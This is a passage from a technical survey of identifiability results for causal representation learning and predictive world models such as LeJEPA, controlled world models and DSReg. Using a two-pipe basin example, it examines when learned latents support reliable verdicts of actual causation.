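One way to remove this ambiguity is to plug the backup. B then no longer depends on P, but B′ still contains 0.6P, so the plug is not a perfect intervention on B′. The other is to record something that the backup affects but the main pipe does not affect directly, such as the electricity the backup's pump uses. The main pipe is then no longer a surrounding parent of the backup. If the electricity use is among the latents and its mechanism also varies enough between environments, the theorems on soft interventions guarantee that B can be recovered without mixing.

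### Before-and-after pairs and discrete latents

Another approach uses pairs of images that show the same scene before and after an intervention. Brehmer and colleagues prove that such pairs are enough to recover the latents up to order and rescaling, without labels for the interventions. The noise terms must be the same in both images, except for the targeted variable's. Each intervention must be perfect and target at most one variable, and every latent must be targeted in some pairs.

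The proof depends on how many numbers can vary. With two latents, two numbers describe the scene before an intervention, and intervening on one latent adds a third. The pairs of before and after states therefore lie on a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. Interventions on different latents give different surfaces, so a learner can group the pairs by target without being told which latent was changed. Brehmer and colleagues tested this on simulated images of a robot arm that operates connected light switches. A model that learned the graph explicitly could get stuck on a wrong one, so the guarantee also depends on successful training. Representing the graph only implicitly made training easier.

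Such pairs are hard to obtain outside a simulator. For the basin, we would need one image from before the backup was plugged and one from after, with the same disturbances in water pressure. In a real video, the pressure changes in the time between the two images.

Discrete latents may be identifiable without interventions. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, consider latents that are either on or off, such as whether a pupil has mastered a skill, and observations such as test answers. Two such latents have four joint states, so there are 24 ways to recode them, compared with infinitely many for continuous variables. Their theorem assumes that each answer depends on only some of the skills, and that the answers affected by one skill never include all those affected by another. For two latents, this leaves eight recodings, which exchange the skills or swap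 "on" and "off". A further assumption, that having all the skills a question needs always raises the expected score, leaves only the order of the latents unknown. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible set of parameter values.

The latents are ambiguous only in their order, but Zhang, Wang and Gu recover the graph only up to Markov equivalence, which means they can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) shows how much this can leave open. If X causes Y and Y causes W, two other graphs imply the same independences, and X has no effect on W in either. In a basin with on-off latents, the data might not show whether the main pipe keeps the backup shut or the backup keeps the main pipe open. A claim that the main pipe's running caused the backup to stay shut would then be indeterminate.

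The assumption about which observations each latent affects also favours variables with their own measurements, such as the flow in a pipe with a gauge. It therefore carries the same risk as choosing variables by their location.

The table compares the data each result requires. The last column concerns verdicts under Halpern's definition, assuming that the models agree on the context and on how each variable would have responded that morning. Recovering the variables does not by itself ensure this agreement.

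| Data required | Ambiguity left | Do verdicts survive? |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect intervention per latent, linear model | Order and scale | Yes |
| Ordinary recordings and one perfect intervention on each of two latents, with genericity | Order and rescaling | Yes |
| Two different perfect interventions per latent, in known pairs | Order and rescaling | Yes |
| Before-and-after pairs with the same noise, covering every latent | Order and rescaling | Yes |
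| One perfect intervention per latent, using only independences | Latents not recovered, some arrows reversible | Only "no", where no path exists |
| Varied environments without perfect interventions | Mixing with surrounding parents | Not always |
| Ordinary recordings, on-off latents with separate effects | Order, and the direction of some arrows | Not always |

### What an agent's actions change

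Every "yes" in the table depends on interventions that each change one true variable. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, says that access to interventional data is often realistic because such data is abundant in robotics, medicine and genomics. However, each of those interventions may not target a single latent variable. In the genetic experiments that Moran and Aragam describe, researchers target one gene at a time, but a latent variable may represent a programme of many genes, and one gene could affect several programmes. Squires and colleagues do not expect every small molecule to alter only one mechanism in a cell, and suggest filtering out the less selective ones. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark with images from before and after an action, assumes only that each action affects one or a few properties of objects.

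The basin shows what can go wrong when an agent's actions serve as the interventions. Suppose a learner treats "valve open" and "valve shut" as two perfect interventions on one latent and compares how often each image appears under them, as in the proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues. Let both disturbances have variance σ². If the backup senses the flow in the main pipe, the logarithm of the ratio is

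(P − ½)/σ².

The learner recovers P, which is correct, because the valve changes only the main pipe's mechanism and the backup then responds to it. But in the original basin, the backup was connected to the valve. The valve then changes both mechanisms, and the logarithm of the ratio is

(P − B)/σ².

The learner recovers the difference between the flows. Suppose it also has recordings from dry and wet days, that the agent uses the valve the same way on both, and that rainwater adds the same amount to each pipe on wet days. The ratio between wet and dry days depends only on P + B. The learner now has the rotated latents and concludes that the agent did not cause the overflow.

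This verdict is determinate but false. The rotated latents meet every assumption of the theorem in these environments, so more recordings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test of whether each environment changes only one latent. They show that if it does, the difference between the inverse covariance matrices has rank at most 2, but this is always true when there are two latents. An environment with the backup plugged would expose the error, because the plug changes the mechanisms of both rotated latents.

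As Jørgensen and colleagues argued, whether an action changes only one variable depends on how we describe the system. We therefore need independent evidence, such as a wiring diagram, that the valve changes only one mechanism. World models also receive the action as an input, information that these theorems do not use, but we can't tell from it whether the backup is connected to the valve or to the main pipe.

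Even if each action changes one variable, the agent may never act on the variable that matters. An agent that only opens and shuts a valve never changes the backup's mechanism. As in the two-sensor example, the learned version of B could then be any mixture B + cP, including the total. Verdicts about preemption depend on what would happen if the backup failed, and an agent has little reason to disable backups while doing its job. Many actions are also soft. When a robot pushes a block, friction still affects how the block moves.

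Backups can also violate faithfulness, which von Kügelgen et al., Brehmer et al., and Ng et al. all assume for the latents. The backup makes up for any change in the main pipe's flow, so if the total flow is a latent with a small disturbance of its own, it is independent of the main pipe's flow even though the main pipe contributes to it. These theorems then do not apply, even with a perfect intervention on every latent.

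Recordings in which equipment occasionally fails could supply some of the missing interventions. If a backup pipe clogs regardless of the flow in the main pipe, the clog is a perfect intervention on B. A power cut that stops the backup and shuts the valve changes both mechanisms, so it isn't a perfect intervention on B.

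## What world models trained by prediction recover

World models such as LeWorldModel learn from recordings of what an agent did and what happened next. No experimenter intervenes for them, for example by plugging a backup pipe, or labels which mechanism changed. But they receive frames in order, usually with the actions, and the impossibility theorems for unordered images don't cover this extra evidence. In 2026, researchers proved several theorems about what models can recover from it. Under strong assumptions, a model trained only to predict its own latents recovers the true variables up to a rotation. That is enough for many kinds of planning but not for verdicts about preemption. A further step can remove the rotation, given an assumption about how the variables appear in the images.

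### Delays and changing mechanisms

Much of the work on sequences assumes that causes act with a delay, so each variable depends on the past state of the others but not on their present state. The present values of the true variables are then independent given the past, and a learner that tests for this independence can reject the mixtures B + cP from the previous section. If the backup responds to the main pipe one frame later, P and B are independent given the previous frame, but P and B + cP are not, because both contain the latest disturbance to P. The learner still cannot reject rotations when the disturbances are Gaussian with equal variance, because rotations then preserve independence. Ruling them out requires something else to vary as well.

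Weiran Yao and co-authors proved in 2022 that time-delayed dependencies can make latent variables identifiable. Two methods by Phillip Lippe and co-authors use interventions in the sequence. CITRIS (2022) requires a record of which variables were intervened on at each step. BISCUIT (2023) requires only the agent's actions, but it assumes that each variable has two modes, such as touched or not touched by a robot, and that no two variables always switch modes together. The original basin violates the second assumption because the valve switches the mechanisms of both pipes at once.

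Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, give a theorem for recordings from several labelled domains, such as a car driving straight and a car in a steady turn. The variables and the mixing function stay the same, but the rules by which the past affects the present differ. If the rules differ in enough ways, the learned latents match the true ones up to order and a monotonic rescaling of each, which never changes a verdict. Fan and colleagues also treat gradual change. As the car enters the turn, they model its transition matrix as a weighted average of the matrices for the pure domains,

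W(t) = Σₖ αₖ(t) W⁽ᵏ⁾,

and their method recovered the weights αₖ(t) with correlations of up to 0.99. To use the theorem on the basin, one would need recordings from periods with, for example, different pumps, and a label for each period.

A less ambitious goal is to recover only the variables that matter for a task, and only as a group. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, prove that this is possible without interventions if training penalises the number of latents connected to each task. The latents for a driving task would then contain the positions of nearby cars but not the colour of billboards, and they could still mix one car's position with another's. Recovery at this level is too coarse to reveal preemption when one pipe is a backup for the other, because both pipes matter for keeping the basin full and so belong to the same group.

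### LeJEPA and the Gaussian world

LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that predicts the latents of the next observation instead of its pixels. The Gaussian term in its training objective comes from LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025. LeJEPA is trained to give pairs of related observations, such as successive frames, the same latents. Unlike LeWorldModel, it has no predictor.

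Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved the first identifiability theorem for this kind of model. In their Gaussian world, the state z consists of n independent latents, each with mean 0 and variance 1. From one frame to the next it changes by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the same for every latent. Each latent drifts back towards its average while the noise keeps its spread constant. The mixing function g can be highly nonlinear. As before, h(z) = enc(g(z)) stands for the learned latents. Training minimises

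E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) having a standard Gaussian distribution.

The theorem states that this loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and that an encoder reaches the minimum exactly when

h(z) = Qz

for some orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The learned latents then also follow the same law of motion as the true ones.

The proof starts from the constraint, which fixes the variance of every learned latent at 1. Minimising the distance between successive frames is then the same as maximising the correlation between a latent's successive values. So we need to know which functions of the state are easiest to predict from one frame to the next.

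Take a single latent with ρ = 0.9. The latent itself has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. Compare its square, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, which is (z² − 1)/√2. Given z, the expected value of z′² − 1 is

ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so the square has a correlation of only ρ² = 0.81. The corresponding cubic, z³ − 3z, has a correlation of ρ³ = 0.729.

These functions are the first Hermite polynomials. Under a Gaussian distribution they are uncorrelated with one another, and any function with finite variance is a sum of them. If a fraction w₁ of a learned latent's variance comes from linear terms, w₂ from quadratic terms, and so on, its correlation with its next value is

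w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only if w₁ = 1. For example, a latent that takes 10% of its variance from a quadratic term has a correlation of 0.891 instead of 0.9. With several latents, a product such as z₁z₂ counts as quadratic, so it carries the same penalty. At the optimum, every learned latent is therefore a linear function of the true ones. Since the learned latents must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, the linear map has to be orthogonal.

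The Gaussian constraint is not enough to recover the state without comparing successive frames. For example, a two-dimensional state can be twisted into a spiral by rotating each point around the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from it. This leaves the state's Gaussian distribution unchanged, so an encoder trained on shuffled frames could learn the twisted state. Training on frames in order discourages this because the twisted latents are harder to predict.

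Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking standard background results as given, and tested the theorem in simulations. A linear readout from the learned latents explained more than 99.9% of the variance of the true latents for up to 2,048 latents. With 4,096 latents, it explained 66% when batches had 256 examples and 99.9% when they had 1,024. It explained 95% for rendered images of a two-jointed arm whose joint angles were sampled to match the Gaussian world. Adding a learned predictor, as LeWorldModel does, made almost no difference in a test with eight latents. These figures don't measure whether each true variable has its own latent, because the readout can combine all the latents.

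### Why the latents must be Gaussian

The same paper also proves a converse. Consider a wider class of worlds in which the latents are independent, have the same distribution in both frames, and change by

zᵢ′ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + noise,

where mᵢ is any function and the noise does not depend on the state. Suppose the learner only has to produce uncorrelated latents with variance 1. If every encoder that minimises the loss is linear in the true latents, then those latents are Gaussian.

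The argument treats time as continuous. Let p be the density of one latent and K the strength of its noise. The most predictable function φ of that latent satisfies

(1/p)(K p φ′)′ = −λφ

for some positive number λ. Linear recovery requires φ to be a straight line, φ(z) = az + b. Then φ′ is the constant a, and the equation becomes

aK (log p)′ = −λ(az + b).

So the slope of log p is linear in z, which makes log p quadratic and p Gaussian. For other well-behaved distributions, the most predictable function is curved but still monotonic. Such a curve alone would not affect attribution, since it only rescales each variable.

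Gaussian latents are necessary in this class but not sufficient, although the paper's summary says "if and only if". The positive theorem also assumes the linear law of motion. Klindt and colleagues give examples of other laws that preserve the Gaussian distribution but make different functions the most predictable.

LeJEPA's identifiability result has been described as an inversion of linear independent component analysis (ICA), which fails on Gaussian sources. For attribution, the two results are more alike than this description suggests, because LeJEPA's guarantee recovers the latents only up to a rotation, and linear ICA can't resolve that rotation when the sources are Gaussian. Gaussian latents make it possible to undo the nonlinear mixing, but they lack the non-Gaussian shape that could have identified the individual sources afterwards.

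Differences in speed could identify them instead. Suppose one latent has ρ = 0.9 and another has ρ = 0.85. After a 45-degree rotation, each new latent helps to predict the other:

| | Effect of first latent | Effect of second latent |
|---|---|---|
| Next value of first latent | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| Next value of second latent | 0.025 | 0.875 |

In the true coordinates, the two entries of 0.025 are zero, so we could look for the rotation that makes them zero. LeJEPA does not do this, because its loss is the same at every rotation even when the speeds differ. An older method, slow feature analysis, can use the differences in speed by extracting one latent at a time, starting with the slowest. It provably recovers the latents up to order and a monotonic rescaling, but in practice it degrades quickly as the number of latents grows.

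All of this assumes that the latents do not influence one another. In the worlds that LeJEPA's theorem covers, each variable depends only on its own past and on fresh noise, so none can be a backup B that responds to a main pipe P. If P influenced B, the true transition matrix would have a nonzero entry off the diagonal, and a learner that looked for a diagonal matrix would pick the wrong variables.

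### Controlled world models

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, allow for both actions and influences between latents. Their world changes by

zₜ₊₁ = Mzₜ + Caₜ + ξₜ,

where a is the action and ξ is Gaussian noise. (They write A and B for the matrices, but here those letters already stand for the action and the backup flow.) The matrix M describes how each latent affects the next state, and C describes what the action does. The state has a standard Gaussian distribution at every step, and the policy that chose the actions may have taken the state into account. The learner trains an encoder with Gaussian latents together with a predictor F, and minimises

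E‖h(zₜ₊₁) − F(h(zₜ), aₜ)‖².

This is close to LeWorldModel's objective. Whether it recovers the world depends on two margins.

The representation margin compares linear with nonlinear functions of the state. Let S be the covariance matrix of Mz + Ca, the predictable part of the next state. The margin is

γ = λmin(S) − λmax(S)²,

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue measures how predictable the least predictable direction of the state is, and the square of the largest is an upper limit on how predictable any purely nonlinear function can be. When γ is positive, the Hermite argument goes through and the best encoder is linear. In a world without actions where every latent has ρ = 0.9, for instance, S is 0.81 times the identity matrix and γ is about 0.15.

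The action margin measures how much the actions vary once the state is known. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average covariance of the actions given the state, so it is positive only if the actions vary in every direction. If the policy always follows a fixed rule a = Gz, the margin is zero. The next state is then (M + CG)z plus noise, and the recordings can't be used to tell how much of the change came from the state and how much from the action. For example, if a driver always brakes equally hard at a given distance from an obstacle, the recordings contain no evidence of what happens without braking.

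Zhang and colleagues prove that if both margins are positive, every model that minimises the loss satisfies

h(z) = Qz and F(ẑ, a) = QMQᵀẑ + QCa

with the same orthogonal matrix Q in both formulas. The trained model is an exact copy of the true system in rotated coordinates. If the predictor is continuous, this holds for every action, including actions that the policy rarely took.

In simulations with a positive representation margin, models trained on a policy without random variation predicted the effects of the policy's own actions well and those of other actions badly. Adding random variation to the policy fixed this. The representation margin was less critical, since errors changed smoothly as it passed through zero. The theorem requires linear dynamics and a mixing function that loses no information. It guarantees recovery of only the average next state, so it does not determine the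 disturbances on a particular occasion.

### Planning survives a rotation

The unknown rotation is often harmless for planning. Klindt and colleagues consider an agent that chooses actions to minimise total expected cost, the sum of a cost at each step and a cost for the final state. If rotating the state never changes these costs, the best plan in the learned latents is also the best plan in the true ones, with the same expected cost. This is because any sequence of actions produces a path in the learned latents that is the true path multiplied by Q, and the costs are the same for both paths.

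This covers LeWorldModel's planning towards a goal image. The encoder rotates the goal along with the state, and

‖Qz − Qz*‖ = ‖z − z*‖,

where z* is the goal. An engineer can therefore use the distance to the goal as a cost without knowing Q. The planning theorem assumes that the model predicts the effects of actions correctly, which is what the theorem on controlled models provides.

### Verdicts about preemption do not

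Attribution requires more of a world model than planning does. A planner only compares the outcomes of different actions, whereas checking condition AC2 of Halpern's definition also involves holding some latents at their actual values. The calculation below is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

Let z be the state just after the action, and let z̃ be the state that another action would have produced with the same disturbances. In the controlled model, latents affect one another only from one step to the next. So if we switch to the other action and hold some of the learned latents at their actual values, we get the state

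z̃ + QᵀΠQ(z − z̃),

where Π is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each latent that we hold and a 0 for each of the others. If we hold none of them, the result is z̃. If we hold all of them, it is z. In both cases Q drops out, but for any other choice the result can depend on Q.

This can change a verdict even when a model meets every assumption of the controlled theorem. Let P and B be the flows in the two pipes, measured as deviations from their averages in standard deviations, and let a be how far the agent opens the valve, also relative to its average:

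P′ = 0.7P + 0.3a + ξ₁
B′ = 0.7B − 0.3a + ξ₂.

Suppose the agent draws a from a standard Gaussian. The disturbances each have variance 0.42, and their covariance is 0.09, perhaps because higher mains pressure raises both flows. The two flows then remain uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The eigenvalues of S are 0.49 and 0.67, so the representation margin is 0.49 − 0.67² ≈ 0.04, and the action margin is 1. Both margins are positive, so the theorem applies.

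On one occasion, both flows start at their averages, there are no disturbances, and the agent chooses a = 1 when it could have chosen a = −1. The basin overflows if P′ + B′ is at least −0.3.

| Case | P′ | B′ | Total | Overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (a = 1) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| a = −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| a = −1, B′ held at −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | No |

In the model whose latents are the flows, the agent's action caused the overflow. A model rotated by 45 degrees has the same loss, but its latents are proportional to the total and the difference of the flows. The action changes only the difference, so in this model, as in the original basin, it does not count as a cause. The two models would choose the same actions to reach any goal image. A preference for uncorrelated disturbances would favor the rotated model over the one with the real pipes, because only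 the rotated model's disturbances are uncorrelated.

Some cases of preemption do have a determinate verdict, because the same rotation applies at every step. Suppose that the backup senses the main pipe and responds one step later:

P′ = 0.8a + ξ₁
B′ = −0.8P + ξ₂.

With random actions and suitable noise, this also meets the assumptions, with a representation margin of 0.23. Suppose the basin overflows if the flows from two successive steps add up to at least −0.5. Both flows again start at their averages, there are no disturbances, and the second action is 0. If the first action is a = 1, the main pipe contributes 0.8 at the first step and the backup contributes −0.64 at the second, so the total is 0.16 and the basin overflows. If a = −1, the total is −0.8 + 0.64 = −0.16, and the basin still overflows. If we set a = −1 but hold the whole state at the second step at its actual value, the one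 it has when a = 1, the total is −0.8 − 0.64 = −1.44 and the basin does not overflow.

Holding the whole state at one step fixed means the same thing in every invertible recoding of the state, including every rotation. The action is therefore a cause in all these models. This result holds only if the outcome depends directly on more than one frame. If the last frame alone shows whether the basin has overflowed, holding the complete state fixed at any step after the action also fixes the outcome.

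### Dependency footprints

To remove the rotation, we need evidence that changes when the latents rotate. The distribution of the latents cannot provide it, as *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) points out, because a rotation leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged. When all the latents have the same speed, as in LeJEPA's Gaussian world, a rotation also leaves the joint distribution of successive states unchanged. *DSReg* therefore looks at how the latents affect the observations.

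One motivating example is a robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If a single latent mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a controller that changes this latent moves both. But the mixing is also visible in the images, because changing the latent alters the pixels around both objects.

The footprint of a latent is the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that it affects. Formally, let

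Dᵣᵢ(z) = ∂xᵣ/∂zᵢ

be the rate at which observed variable r changes with latent i. Variable r belongs to the footprint of latent i unless this rate is zero almost everywhere. The main assumption, called Structural Diversity, is that no two latents have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. For example, a lamp that affects every pixel has a footprint that contains the cup's.

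A latent that mixes two others normally affects everything that either of them affects. Suppose the cup affects pixels 1 and 2 and the lamp affects pixels 1, 2 and 3, for a total of five dependencies. If we rotate the two latents into each other, each mixture affects all three pixels, for a total of six. DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularisation) searches for a rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that every such rotation recovers the true latents up to order and sign.

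The proof matches each mixed latent with a different true latent that it contains, which is always possible because a rotation is invertible. Replacing a mixed latent with its match never adds dependencies, since the match's footprint is part of the mixed latent's footprint. If all the footprints are different, at least one replacement removes a dependency, so a set that contains mixed latents cannot have the fewest dependencies.

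The theorem also needs a no-cancellation condition. For each observed variable r, consider the latents that affect it. The condition states that

Σᵢ cᵢDᵣᵢ(z) = 0 for almost all z

is possible only if every constant cᵢ is zero. Otherwise, a mixture could leave an observed variable unchanged even though its ingredients affect that variable. For example, if a pixel's brightness is z₁ + z₂, it does not respond when z₁ rises and z₂ falls by the same amount. So the condition rules out any observed variable that responds linearly to two or more latents. In one test, Zheng and colleagues blended linear and nonlinear responses. DSReg returned a wrong rotation when the responses were entirely linear, but a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough for mostly correct recovery.

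DSReg takes a trained encoder and fits a linear regression of the observations on the latents around each of many sample points. It then looks for the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the regression coefficients, which approximates counting the nonzero ones. It needs no labels and does not retrain the encoder. The table shows results for encoders trained on rendered images, scored by the average correlation between each true latent and its best-matching learned latent.

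| Images | LeJEPA | LeJEPA with DSReg |
|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured parts of varying brightness | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Eight objects moving in separate lanes | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3D scenes with Gaussian factors | 0.640 | 0.921 |

A readout that uses all the latents does equally well before and after the rotation, since a rotation loses no information. The rotation helps when a module can use only a few latents. One test used a handful of labelled examples to choose a single latent for each factor in the first set of images. Before the rotation, predictions from that latent were worse than guessing the average, but afterwards they explained 88% of the variance. When two latents had identical footprints, DSReg recovered the pair but could not separate them, as the theory predicts. Zheng and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated and rendered data.

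### DSReg and the controlled basin

Zheng and colleagues build on LeJEPA's theorem, which assumes that no latent influences another. But their proof uses only the theorem's conclusion, that the learned latents are a rotation of true latents with a standard Gaussian distribution. The theorem on controlled models has the same conclusion. One can therefore infer that DSReg also applies to a controlled model that meets the two margin conditions, as long as the footprints are distinct and nothing cancels. After the final rotation, the learned transition matrices equal M and C up to the order and signs of the latents, so one could tell from them which variables influence which and what the action affects.

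The published experiments do not test this combination. Zheng and colleagues used environments with actions, including Push-T, but in those they rotated the true state themselves. The results show that DSReg can remove a rotation in such environments, but not that training a controlled model there would produce one.

Suppose the camera in the controlled basin example records one gauge on each pipe. P affects only the main gauge and B only the backup gauge, so DSReg returns the two flows. This gives a determinate verdict that the agent's action caused the overflow. The verdict is correct if there is a backup behind the wall.

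If there is a diverter instead, the true variables are the total flow and the difference between the flows. Each affects both gauges, so they have identical footprints and the theorem does not apply. But the recordings are the same as before, so DSReg still returns the two flows, and the verdict based on them is wrong.

Adding a third gauge that measures the total flow into the basin does not help. The table counts how many latents affect each gauge.

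| Latents | Main gauge | Backup gauge | Total gauge | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two flows | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total and difference | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The total and the difference now have distinct footprints, because only the total affects the third gauge. But the main gauge responds to a fixed combination of the two, which violates the no-cancellation condition, and DSReg again selects the flows. Making the gauges nonlinear would not change this as long as each pipe's gauge responds only to the flow in that pipe.

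Zheng and colleagues suggest detecting cancellations by checking whether an observed variable responds to its latents in fewer independent ways than it has latents. The third gauge does, because it responds to two flows only through their sum. But this is true whether there is a backup or a diverter, so the check does not show which variables are right. With only two gauges, the check gives no warning. DSReg's assumptions thus take the place of the experiment of plugging the backup pipe. Anyone who relies on them for a verdict needs a reason to think that the variables with the fewest traces in the image are also the ones with separate mechanisms.

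DSReg also cannot return correlated variables, because every rotation of uncorrelated Gaussian latents is uncorrelated. In the controlled basin, the covariance of the disturbances exactly offset the valve's tendency to push the flows in opposite directions. If the disturbances were independent, the flows would have a correlation of about −0.18, and no rotation would recover both. With one gauge on each pipe, the candidates with the fewest dependencies keep one flow intact and mix some of it into the other, for example P and B + 0.18P. The action still counts as a cause with these latents, but it would not if the mixture were B + 0.5P.

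## How approximate recovery affects verdicts

The theorems on learned world models describe the best possible encoder, trained on unlimited data from a world that meets their assumptions. A real encoder is imperfectly optimized and trained on finite data from a world that meets the assumptions only roughly, so its latents only approximate the true variables. This usually makes predictions slightly less accurate. But a verdict of actual causation is either yes or no, so a small error can reverse it.

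### LeJEPA's error bound

Klindt and colleagues prove that recovery in their Gaussian world degrades gradually. Let δ be the excess loss, which is the amount by which the training loss exceeds the lowest value possible for latents with the same total variance. Let ε measure how far the covariance matrix of the learned latents is from the identity matrix. Then there is an orthogonal matrix Q for which

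E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

D limits how nonlinear the encoder can be. Nonlinear components have a correlation of at most ρ² between successive frames, compared with ρ for linear ones. Each unit of variance in nonlinear components therefore adds at least 2(ρ − ρ²) to the loss, so if the excess loss is δ, these components have a total variance of at most D. The squared term limits how far the linear part can be from a rotation.

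The table shows the bound for δ = ε = 0.01. The last column is the square root of the bound, which limits the root-mean-square error summed over all latents. Each true latent has a standard deviation of 1.

| ρ | D | Bound | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.770 | 0.88 |

When successive frames are nearly identical, a nonlinear latent is almost as predictable as a linear one, so the same excess loss allows much more error in the recovered variables.

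In experiments where Klindt and colleagues knew the true latents, the bound held in all but a few runs, and they attribute the exceptions to sampling noise. The excess loss predicted the error much better than ε did. But we can't calculate the excess loss without knowing ρ, which is a property of the true latents. If we estimate ρ from the learned latents instead, the excess loss is zero for every encoder, because the loss is then just another way of writing the correlation of the learned latents. Training loss can help rank models trained on the same data, but it does not show how far the best model's latents are from the true ones.

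For controlled models, Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound that depends on the representation margin. In the controlled basin example, this margin is only about 0.04, so with an excess loss of 0.01, the nonlinear variance could be as high as about 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, out of a total variance of 2 for the two latents.

### A safety margin for verdicts

We can derive from Halpern's definition how much error a verdict can tolerate. No published work appears to state this condition. Suppose the outcome occurs when some score, such as the total flow into the basin, reaches a threshold c. A contingency consists of an alternative action and a set of latents held at their actual values. The action is a cause if the score falls below c in at least one contingency. If errors in the model can change each score by at most E, then

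- a "yes" is safe if the model's score is below c − E in at least one contingency, and
- a "no" is safe if the model's score is at least c + E in every contingency.

A correct "no" is harder to guarantee than a correct "yes", because a single wrong score can produce a false "yes", and with 20 latents there are about a million sets of latents to hold fixed for each alternative action. A false "no" occurs only if the model wrongly scores every contingency in which the outcome would really have failed.

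In the controlled basin, the agent's action was a cause because the basin would not have overflowed with the other action and the backup flow held at its actual value. The total flow, measured from its average, would have been −0.6, which is 0.3 below the overflow threshold of −0.3. Suppose a model has the right variables, but its latents are off by 0.24 in each state, as in the middle row of the table. The contingency combines the main flow from one state with the backup flow from another, so the two errors could add up to 0.48. The model could then predict a total of −0.12, which is still an overflow, and the verdict would be "no". To guarantee a "yes", the error in each state would have to be below 0.15.

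This example assumes that something has already removed the rotation. Zheng and colleagues prove that DSReg does so approximately if the errors in its estimates of what each latent affects stay below a certain margin. This margin depends on the true latents, so we can't calculate it from the recordings. But a verdict does not require the rotation to be removed exactly. If a rotation of t degrees remains in the controlled basin, the total in the relevant contingency is

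1.2 sin² t − 0.6.

It stays below −0.3 as long as t is less than 30 degrees, so the verdict is still correct.

### States missing from the recordings

LeJEPA's bound limits the average error, so the error in any particular state could be much larger. A mean squared error of 0.06 could mean an error of 0.24 everywhere, or no error in 99% of states and an error of 2.4 in the other 1%. Even if the mean squared error were 0.0002, the error could exceed 0.15 in almost 1% of states, and the contingency we need might be one of them.

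In preemption cases, the contingency is often a state that never occurs in the recordings. In the original basin, the backup opens whenever the agent leaves the valve shut, and the verdict depends on what happens when both pipes are dry. With the valve shut, this requires a disturbance of −1 litre in the backup pipe. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 litres, that is ten standard deviations, so the camera will never record this state.

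The recordings also contain almost no examples of the basin staying below the brim. The total flow is close to 1 litre and reaches the threshold of 0.5 litres about 99.98% of the time. A more reliable backup leaves less evidence in the recordings about what happens without it. A network that predicts an overflow in every state would be almost perfectly accurate on these recordings. Even if its latents were exactly the two pipe flows, it would predict an overflow with both pipes dry, and the resulting verdict would be that the agent's action was not a cause.

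### Actions the agent rarely takes

The alternative action can be just as rare. The theorem on controlled models requires a positive action margin, and a little random variation in the agent's policy is enough to provide one. But a slightly suboptimal model can still be badly wrong about actions the agent seldom tries.

For any small error δ, Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose mean squared error is δ on the agent's usual actions but δ/m on more varied actions, where m is the action margin. If the policy follows a fixed rule plus random variation with standard deviation σ, then m = σ², so with σ = 0.1 the error is 100 times larger on the varied actions. Their result does not show that training will find such a predictor.

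In the controlled basin, suppose the agent sets the valve by a fixed rule plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model could then ignore the valve and predict both flows from the previous state, which almost determines how the agent will set the valve. This would add only

2 × (0.3 × 0.1)² = 0.0018

to the loss. Disturbances of the size assumed earlier add 0.84 to the loss of even a perfect model. Yet in the model that ignores the valve, the agent's actions change nothing, so the agent is never a cause of anything.

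Zhang and colleagues found that such errors also affect planning. They trained models on 100,000 transitions each and varied σ from 0 to 1 without changing the overall spread of the actions. Each model then chose among 210 action sequences to reach a goal. When σ was low, the chosen sequence could end far from the predicted position, even though the encoder had recovered the state well. The planning error almost disappeared when σ was high.

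### When the assumptions are false

LeJEPA did well with randomly sampled joint angles on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints, a shoulder and a wrist. Klindt and colleagues also trained it on pairs of images a fixed number of frames apart, taken from 10,000 episodes in a dataset for LeWorldModel. In these episodes, a policy that had learned to reach targets controlled the arm. The researchers measured recovery with R², the share of a variable's variance that a linear readout from the latents explains. An R² of zero means the readout is no better than guessing the average.

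The table shows the results with this goal-directed data, compared with 0.95 for random angles.

| Frames between paired images | R² for shoulder | R² for wrist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Images one frame apart were almost identical, so comparing them provided little information. The angles also violated the Gaussian assumption, in part because the policy kept the wrist near two preferred positions. In the first row, the latents might still contain the wrist angle in some nonlinear form, but we could not keep the wrist still by holding any combination of latents fixed. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk.

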